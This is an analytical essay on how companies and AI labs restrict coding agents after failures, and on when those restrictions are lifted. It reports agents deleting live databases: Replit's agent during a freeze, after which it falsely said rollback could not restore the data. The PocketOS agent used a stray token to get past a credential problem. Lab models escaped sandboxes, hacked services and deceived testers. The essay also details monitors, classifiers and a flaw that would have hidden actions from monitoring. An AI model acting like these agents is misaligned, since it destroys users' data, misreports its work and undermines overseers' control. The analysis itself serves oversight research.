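Companies required approval for risky software changes long before they had agents. In 2019 DORA, now a research programme at Google Cloud, studied approval by people outside the team that wrote the software, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board. DORA found that outside approval slowed delivery, with no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA (2019) recommended review by colleagues during development, with automation to detect, prevent and correct problems early. Team Topologies' *When DORA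 metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

Those comparisons don't prove that the approval boards were useless. A company that has suffered bad failures is more likely to set up a board, and if the board then brought its failure rate down to the average, the board would seem to have had no effect. DORA also counts speed as part of performance, so a slow approval process lowers a company's score even if it prevents accidents.

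The findings also concern code written by people and approved by others who hadn't worked on it. An engineer who approves her own agent's commands knows what she asked for, so she is more like the colleague DORA recommends as a reviewer than the distant board it criticises. That evidence is more relevant to rules that send the agent's work up the hierarchy, such as the sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly adopted.

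DORA's 2025 survey on AI covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). Google Cloud (2025) reports that 90% of them used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. More than 80% believed it had made them more productive. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the effect on teams as higher output, often with less stability.

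Google Cloud recommends strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback to counter the instability. The survey covers AI assistance of every kind, so it doesn't show whether approving each of an agent's actions would help. But such approval is harder to sustain as output grows. Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a software vendor's commentary on a later DORA report, describes changes that arrive sooner and then wait for review.

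### A week of 1,000 actions

Consider an agent that, like the hypothetical company's, takes 1,000 actions in a five-day week, but gets four of them wrong. If an engineer spends two minutes on each action, a blanket gate takes just over 33 hours a week. The table compares it with a targeted gate on the 50 actions that look riskiest:

| Gate | Share of faults caught among reviewed actions | Hours a week | Faults caught | Hours per fault caught |
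|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 80% | 33.3 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| Every action | 30% | 33.3 | 1.2 | 27.8 |
| 50 actions containing three of the faults | 80% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 actions containing one of the faults | 80% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

At $75 an hour, the blanket gate costs $2,500 a week. Under the break-even rule, it pays for itself only if the average fault costs more than about $780 when review catches 80% of faults, or about $2,080 when it catches 30%.

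If engineers caught 80% of the faults they reviewed under either gate, the blanket gate would always catch at least as many as the targeted one, and the only question would be whether the extra catches were worth the time. But if reviewing every action makes engineers less attentive, so that they catch 30% under the blanket gate and 80% under the targeted one, the targeted gate catches more as long as it covers more than three eighths of all faults. A team that has correctly diagnosed the failure should easily cover that share, but one that has guessed wrong might not.

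Two minutes per decision is also optimistic. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved everything. At that pace, 1,000 approvals take a little over two hours, and a manager might conclude that reviewing every action takes almost no time. But reviewers working that fast would probably catch fewer mistakes, since few people can work out in eight seconds what an unfamiliar database command will do.

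### The case for a blanket gate

A team that has just lost its orders table has sensible reasons to require approval for every agent action for a while. It doesn't know the cause, the next failure could be just as bad, one setting is simpler than a list of rules, and the approval requirement gives the team time to investigate.

Not knowing the cause is the best of these reasons. If the engineers guess wrong, a targeted gate may cover only one fault in four, and even a tired reviewer checking every action would catch more. But reviewing every action requires fresh reviewers. If one engineer reviewed 200 actions a day and caught 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5% afterwards, as in Anthropic's test, she would catch 8% overall. Four engineers reviewing 50 each would probably do better. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long unbroken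 runs of approvals.

The need for time to investigate is a weaker reason to review every action, because the team could stop the agent for a day instead. At two minutes each, reviewing a day's 200 actions would take one engineer nearly seven hours, and that time might be worth more than the agent's work. Stopping the agent also prevents all further faults, whereas a reviewer misses some. Review is preferable if the business depends on the agent's work, or if the engineers want to see what it proposes next.

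Requiring approval for every action is simple to switch on, and Yan's results suggest that people struggle to write good rules, but the requirement is harder to keep in place. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to the August announcement, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A manager's order to approve everything may therefore stop being followed within weeks unless the company also prevents individuals from changing the setting.

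Severe harm is a reason to guard the actions that could cause it. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the company's agent is similar, it takes about eight irreversible actions in a week of 1,000, which an engineer could review in about 16 minutes. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode. A team can also forbid actions that could cause the worst outcomes. For example, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

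People who want every action checked can have a program do it, since a program doesn't tire. At the error rates in Anthropic's evaluation, a classifier would catch about 3.3 of the four faults in a week of 1,000 actions and wrongly block about four harmless actions. The agent can often find another way to do blocked work, so few blocks need to reach a person. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, but the user is interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

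At the largest scale, people can review only a small share of agents' actions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic oversees its internal agents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, those agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At two minutes each, people would have needed 33 million hours to review them. Instead, an automated monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Like a 97% approval rate, the monitor's low block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to plant known faults among the agents' actions and count how many the monitor stops.

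## Cases from companies and individual developers

Hardly anyone publishes what an agent was allowed to do before and after a failure, so every case below has gaps. Amazon's case is the most widely reported and the most disputed. The company has confirmed a new peer-review rule in its cloud division but denies requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes to its shopping site.

### The Kiro interruption at Amazon's cloud division

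Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that users can configure which actions it may take. The spokesperson also said the engineer involved in the failure had been using an access role with broader permissions than expected. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

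These statements don't make clear whether someone had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation or had approved the command that caused the failure. If the requests were off, switching them back on would at least have given an engineer a chance to stop the command. If an engineer approved it, more requests of the same kind would have added little protection.

According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, Kiro decided in mid-December 2025 to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. Rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a test system, but on a live one it cuts off the users. Amazon identifies the system as Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' AWS spending, and says the event affected one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial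 Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that the region count makes the event sound smaller than it was, because Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China partition. Other accounts exaggerate the event, such as Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, which says Kiro took down AWS itself for 13 hours.

In its reply of 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

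I think the deletion could be both "user error" and "agent error". The broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, though perhaps few would have chosen that repair on a live system. Amazon's diagnosis matters mostly because it implies fixing everyone's access rather than fixing Kiro.

The safeguards Amazon announced include "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule concerns access by agents. Quinn describes the rule as a review of AI-generated changes, which is narrower than Amazon's wording.

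Amazon's statement also fits two different readings of the rule. A colleague might check an engineer's access rights once, before she receives them, which would take a few minutes and catch an overly broad role. Or a colleague might approve each use of those rights, which would delay a lot of routine work that has never gone wrong, including work done without any agent. The statement gives no condition for ending the rule, and there is no public sign that Amazon has since relaxed it.

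AWS's later advice to customers goes further than the rule. In November 2026 its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and in many cases far fewer, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. If Kiro was acting under the engineer's role in December, it already had no more permissions than the engineer, so only narrower permissions would have helped.

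AWS guidance also warns against widening an agent's permissions each time it gets an access-denied error, without asking whether it should have that access. Each change looks harmless, and no single review catches how much access the agent has gained overall. A restriction can disappear this way without anyone deciding to lift it. The guidance adds that reviewing an agent's access once a year, or only after an incident, is too slow, because agents' permissions can drift much faster than people's.

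### The disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). More than 22,000 users reported problems, and Amazon blamed a software deployment at the time (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

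The next Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, went through the outages at a weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times reported from internal emails and briefings that the meeting would also introduce new limits on engineers' use of AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the new part would have been an approval specifically for AI-assisted work. It is not publicly known how much Amazon's AI tools could do on their own before this.

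According to Rogelberg, Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, and that the meeting was a regular weekly review. In a public statement, which Quinn dates to 11 March, Amazon also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the damage to its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too far.

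Amazon's account of the causes is compatible with more of the reporting than its tone suggests. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions, writes that a briefing for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted that line before the meeting. Amazon's statement covers only a few outages in a single week, so it could be right even if the deleted line was right about the preceding months. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since it could include a person typing in a change that an AI tool recommended. The deletion itself proves little, because whoever made it may have been removing an embarrassing fact or correcting an unsupported claim.

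Amazon's denial directly contradicts the reporting on the sign-off rule. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an obvious interest in denying that it distrusts them. But internal documents often describe plans that change before anyone carries them out, and Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company then dropped, or individual teams may have adopted one that was never company policy. I would treat the sign-off as a reported plan, not as a rule that Amazon's engineers are known to have followed. The Decoder's article presents the rule as settled and leaves out the denial.

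As reported, the rule would have covered many correct changes. It sorted work by the engineer's seniority and by whether AI had helped, so a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling fix would have needed approval, while a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the checkout would not. If ten junior and mid-level engineers each made five AI-assisted changes a week and each approval took 15 minutes, a senior colleague would spend 12.5 hours a week on approvals. Engineers could also avoid the delay by not mentioning that they had used AI, and their changes would then skip approval without anyone noticing.

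Senior sign-off might not have prevented the incident that Amazon does connect with AI, either. The tool gave advice and a person acted on it, so there was no agent action to block. A senior engineer could have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. The reports of the sign-off requirement give no condition for ending it, and if Amazon's denial is accurate, there was never a restriction to relax.

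### The 90-day code safety reset

Business Insider reported a different measure from internal documents, also under Treadwell's name. According to NDTV, Amazon would begin a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers would have to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes it as a temporary measure for roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. It was meant to add "controlled friction" while the company built longer-term safeguards.

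The reset depends on which system a change affects, apparently regardless of who wrote it or with what tool. This may explain part of the dispute, because Amazon could truthfully say it had introduced no approval requirement specifically for engineers working with AI, even though an engineer who used AI to change the checkout now needed two reviewers, like everyone else. This is my inference, which no published document confirms.

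The reset in effect requires a review before every change an AI agent makes to those 335 systems, including kinds of change that had always gone well. It doesn't affect the agent's work elsewhere. The restriction therefore depends on how much damage a mistake could do, not on the kind of mistake that happened. That seems sensible because, by Amazon's account, the outages were unrelated. Amazon had no single kind of change to blame, but it could tell which systems it most needed to protect.

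The reset is also the only restriction in this section with a stated end. An end date means somebody has to decide what happens next. But 90 days without a severe outage would be weaker evidence than it might seem. If such outages occur at random, the rule of three means that this record would rule out only a rate above about one a month, and only while double review is in place.

If the reset began in mid-March, it was due to end in mid-June 2026. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether the company ended it, extended it or made it permanent.

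By October, Amazon was publicly enthusiastic about AI coding. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo telling engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible and to expect it at the centre of software engineering. The memo is not evidence that the caution of March had ended or that anyone had relaxed the rule requiring two reviews of every change to the payment system, because a company can keep that rule and still ask engineers to use AI more.

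The memo argues that long-term outcomes are the best measure of engineers' work, but that they can arrive late, be hard to measure and be hard to separate from other trends. For the same reasons, it would have been hard to judge whether the reset's 90 days of extra review had made the shopping site more reliable, especially if the longer-term safeguards arrived during that period.

### Replit's deleted database

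Replit's agent builds and runs software for people who may not be able to program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. The agent worked directly on the application's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but nothing in the product enforced the freeze.

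During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, it then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and started rebuilding the records by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Over that weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application would change only a test copy. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and said that the agent would have to search Replit's documentation. He pointed out that customers could already restore a whole project from a backup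 with one click, and offered Lemkin a refund.

Separating the test database from the live one restricts one kind of access. Even changes the agent would have made correctly now go to the test copy first, but the agent can still make them without asking anyone. Users lose little beyond having to move finished changes to the live system. Requiring approval for each database command would have protected the data only to the extent that users could read those commands, and many of Replit's customers can't.

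Masad gave no condition for ending the separation between the agent and live data, and it doesn't need one, because six months of good behavior on a copy would not be reason enough to reconnect them. Replit soon gave its agent more freedom in another way. In September 2025, less than two months after the deletion, it released a version that the company said could work on its own for up to 200 minutes at a time. Replit released this as a new product and did not announce the end of any restriction, but the separate databases had made long unsupervised runs less risky. Lemkin publicly welcomed Replit's changes and kept building software with it.

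### Two developers' own accounts

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website onto DataTalks.Club's AWS account, and he let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has already built. Grigorev had changed computers and the file was missing, so the agent began to duplicate existing systems.

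The developer stopped the agent and asked it to remove the duplicates. When he supplied the old state file, the agent started working from it, then ran the Terraform command that destroys everything listed in the file, including the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' submissions, and the automatic backups. AWS support found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

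Grigorev published his new rules with his account of the incident, for which he blamed mostly himself. The agent may no longer run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and carries out destructive actions himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform can't remove, and automated a regular test that a backup can be restored. The ban covers Terraform commands that the agent had run correctly, including ones that only add resources, but doesn't affect the agent's other coding work. He gave no criterion or date for ending the ban, and he doesn't seem to have reported lifting it.

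Most of Grigorev's other changes would have saved the database whether he or the agent had run the command. He might have made the same mistake by hand with the wrong state file. Since Terraform can no longer delete the backups, he could probably let the agent run harmless commands again at little risk. If he hasn't, it may be because reading every plan takes a solo developer only a few minutes a week.

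The other account comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job on his test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It looked for another way to get access, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted his data. Crane wrote that this took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and the backups Railway kept of it.

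Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data, so the agent's permissions before the failure are hard to state. He had given the agent a job on the test system and instructed it not to do anything destructive unasked, but any program that could read his files could use the token to delete his customers' bookings. A team that had listed what its agent was allowed to do would not have included this ability.

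In his account, Crane mostly demands changes from suppliers rather than setting new rules for his own agent. He wanted tokens with narrower powers, confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and backups stored elsewhere. Railway's chief executive said that the company had recovered the data and changed the route the agent had used, so that deletions there take effect only after a delay. The delay applies to every customer who deletes a volume, including the great majority who mean to, but it barely inconveniences them and makes deletions reversible. Crane's public statements don't make clear what he now lets his own agents do.

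### The cases compared

The table separates changes to the agent's freedom from changes that apply whoever acts.

| Case | Change to the agent's freedom | Change that applies whoever acts | Correct work also covered | Exit condition | Later relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | None announced for Kiro alone | Peer review for production access | Possibly all routine production access | None stated | None known |
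| Amazon sign-off, March 2026 (Amazon denies it) | Senior approval of junior and mid-level engineers' AI-assisted changes | Updated internal guidance | All such changes, however minor | None reported | Nothing to relax, if the denial is right |
| Amazon reset, March 2026 (reported) | None specific to AI | Two reviews and documentation | All changes to about 335 systems | 90 days | Unknown |
| Replit, July 2025 | No direct changes to live data during development | One-click restore, already available | All database changes during development | None stated | Separation kept; longer unsupervised runs from September 2025 |
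| Grigorev, 2026 | No Terraform commands | Deletion protection, separate and tested backups | Harmless Terraform commands | None stated | None known |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unclear | Delayed deletion at Railway | Intended deletions | None stated | None known |

Some changes both limit the agent and guard against human error. Replit's separate databases reduce the agent's access, but they would also protect live data from a careless person working on the test copy.

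Nobody in these cases is known to have withdrawn an agent completely or required approval for everything it did. The restrictions applied to the system at risk or to the kind of command that had gone wrong. The reported sign-off comes closest to a requirement that every action be approved, but it is also the one restriction whose existence is disputed.

The missing exit conditions matter more for changes that slow work down. A backup or a delayed deletion doesn't slow the agent, so its owner has no reason to remove it later. A ban on Terraform or a requirement for two reviewers slows work every week. Without an end date or a test for lifting it, such a rule may stay in place long after the reason for it has gone, or people may quietly stop following it. Readers can't tell from the public record which has happened, because neither gets reported.

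### Why these failures became public

The six cases are a small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. People heard about them because the damage was dramatic, the company was famous or the victim had an audience. Minor failures, such as an agent editing the wrong file and the user reversing the edit a minute later, don't make the news.

Selective publicity can make restrictions look much more common than they are. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times. Ten failures destroy a live database, and all ten lead people to cut the agent's permissions. The other 990 are minor, and one in ten of them leads to such a cut. Overall, about 11% of failures lead to tighter permissions. If half of the database failures become public but only one in 200 of the minor ones, a reader will find about ten cases, roughly 55% of which led to a cut. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, which also covered mild failures,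 the most common longer-term change was to the agent's instructions.

The remedy also depends on the kind of failure. Three of the six cases involve lost databases, so many of the remedies are backups and protection against deletion, which would not help someone whose agent keeps misreporting its test results.

Publicity can also change what companies do and say about a failure. GeekWire remarked that Amazon's February rebuttal came after the Financial Times story had spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a site that ranks technology news. Quinn, a persistent critic of AWS, could not recall the company ever publishing such a correction about an ordinary outage. After such publicity, a company may announce a restriction to reassure customers or deny one to protect a product, while an engineering team whose agent fails in private has neither motive.

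Restrictions get the least news coverage when they end. Several outlets covered the start of Amazon's 90-day reset within days, but none had a reason to report its end. Individual developers write about a failure soon after it happens, while readers are interested, and seldom report a year later that they have gone back to letting the agent run its own commands.

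## Cases from AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how some of their restrictions began and ended. The most complete account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It concerns a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and that had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry.

### A long-running model returns to limited use

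OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. The model more than once exceeded the limits people had set for it, in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI then closed all access to it. Nobody is known to have done this with an agent after the commercial outages.

While access was closed, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better on long jobs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When employees got the model back, it had less autonomy than before, but they didn't have to approve every step. The monitor still depends on the user's judgement, so approval fatigue could weaken it.

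OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and had noticed no serious circumvention by the time of the post, several weeks later.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays, and how high the rate of serious misses could be depends heavily on it. If there were 20 replays and none contained a serious miss, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 14%. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave again when it meets the same situation. If it misbehaved in only ten of the 20 replays, the monitor would have had only ten chances to fail, and the bound would rise to about 26%.

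The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. A low rating may well be right, since the worst result was probably some lost work on one machine. But the rating should reflect what the command could have done rather than what it did, and OpenAI doesn't explain which it used.

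A more basic limit is that OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so passing the replay shows only that it fixed the problems it knew about. OpenAI could have made the test harder by replaying only failures it had set aside while designing the monitor. The few weeks of renewed use are better evidence in this respect, because employees brought new tasks. But OpenAI relied partly on the monitor to notice trouble, and it doesn't say how many sessions took place in those weeks.

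OpenAI called the first version of the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned them to interrupt people less without weakening them. Starting strict and relaxing later is sensible when nobody yet knows how often the monitor will raise false alarms. But a replay of past failures can't measure false alarms, because it contains no ordinary work. The team would need to run the monitor on ordinary sessions to count needless interruptions, then rerun the old failures after each adjustment to check that it still catches them. OpenAI has published neither a count of needless interruptions nor a catch rate after the adjustments.

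OpenAI used a much larger sample of ordinary work before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a later model. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour with Astra as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample that size can expose failures too rare to appear in a few replays, though the results include only what the monitors flag.

In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI doesn't say who decided to restore access or name any outside body that checked the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a general procedure for deploying the company's most advanced capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it followed this procedure here.

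### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, one day after its post about the long-running model.

The two failures happened in different settings. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its models and on its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor all the other work in which models used tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had not applied them to the evaluation. A restriction that covers only the setting where an agent last failed can miss the same kind of behaviour elsewhere.

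According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each research workload separately. Some workloads resumed under new controls, and others had to wait for changes. This let harmless work resume before anyone had solved the hardest problems. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which also helped it gather evidence about the remaining work.

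OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practises tasks and receives a higher score for doing them well, so the model may perform thousands of actions before anyone uses it. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to see how the models behaved. Smaller runs are less risky, but they may not reveal problems that appear only in a more capable model.

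The incident was only one reason for these restrictions. OpenAI had also found early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework, and from 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have tightened the restrictions in response to the incident alone.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI describes the requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but it has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to check whether the run met them.

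The extra oversight stayed in place after work resumed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Three ways to replay a failure

OpenAI had tested the long-running model by putting it back into old situations. For the Hugging Face incident, it used two other methods, which answer different questions.

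In one test, OpenAI played a recording of the incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because a recording doesn't change, engineers can use it to compare two versions of a monitor fairly. But it can't show what the agents would have done if someone had interrupted them, or whether a person would have acted on the alert.

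The other was to build a new test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation, with planted targets that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The new test measures the model's own behaviour, which matters if a monitor fails. But a model might behave better because it recognises a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI later told developers in its training guidelines to track whether models know they are being tested.

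A real incident on 20 September tested a part of the system that neither method had covered. A research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have blocked it. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as planned, so someone had to cancel it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, people took about five times as long as it allowed.

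In the Hugging Face case, a delay of two and a half hours would still have left more than 27 hours to stop the attack, but a faster attack might leave no time. A laboratory that wants to rely on its monitoring therefore has to rehearse the whole response, including the shutdown, on a harmless run, because replaying a recording tests only the alarm.

### The September pause and what had resumed by December

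OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident, just over three weeks after restarting its largest run. This time it tried to find new failures as well as reproduce old ones. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of copies of its research systems, and they escaped their test environments and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, after 11 days.

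This is stronger evidence than a replay because the agents were free to look for weaknesses that nobody had listed. It's also harder to interpret, because finding several serious flaws in under two weeks made the system safer but also suggests that there may be more. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. There could still be difficult routes, or easy ones that would set off an alarm.

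METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also examined the system in a pilot review and published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

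Two restrictions remained. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident, and it now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. It intends to keep the internet restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it doesn't specify which safeguards, so staff know that the restriction could end but not how to judge when it should.

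OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that training was still offline on 18 November. The pause had ended by 1 December, when InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what happened to the smaller runs it was holding back in September.

OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, because in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not one of the paused models. It hopes to train the same underlying model further and produce later versions from it.

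### Anthropic's partial return

Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own.

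Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes how both resumed. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and searched records of recent evaluations for earlier escapes. It found no escapes from its own sandboxes, but it found faulty settings that models had used. Anthropic was still fixing these when it reported that the evaluations were running again.

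Outside evaluators had to meet different conditions. They now have to verify the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor the run live. Checking for a solution addresses a likely cause of trouble, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Anthropic published no results from a trial of these conditions before it let the evaluations resume.

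It also had not finished investigating why the models behaved as they did. It suspected that the models' own reasoning had led them to mistake the real internet for a simulation, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Resuming this kind of work before knowing the cause is defensible, because evaluators deliberately remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do and so have to rely on containment whether or not the model has improved. The same argument would be much weaker for an agent with access to customers' data.

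In a follow-up to the August post, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had since added tests for the behaviour in the incidents, including a badly configured task with no permitted solution. Like OpenAI's planted targets, these tests require future models to avoid a past failure, but Anthropic reported them only after evaluations had resumed.

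Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments (the practice tasks in which models learn) for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still closed until a person could review them, and others until a classifier was improved. These exit conditions are usable because an engineer can tell what has to happen before a closed environment reopens.

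In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month after finding that faulty ones were getting into training. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and let each flagged one back into training only after it was repaired and recertified. But certification depends on human reviewers judging warnings correctly, and Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use.

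Teams can also meet all their exit criteria while a failure goes undetected in an area the criteria don't cover. That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its former job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the earliest of the evaluation incidents had happened in April and remained undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress. Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

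### Who decided, and who checked

Restricting an agent that people already use reduces the autonomy it has in real work. Pausing training stops a model from learning, and its users may notice only that the next version comes later. OpenAI's long-running model is a case of restricted use, although only employees had access to it. The later pauses applied to research systems and unreleased models, so they did not directly change what customers' agents could do.

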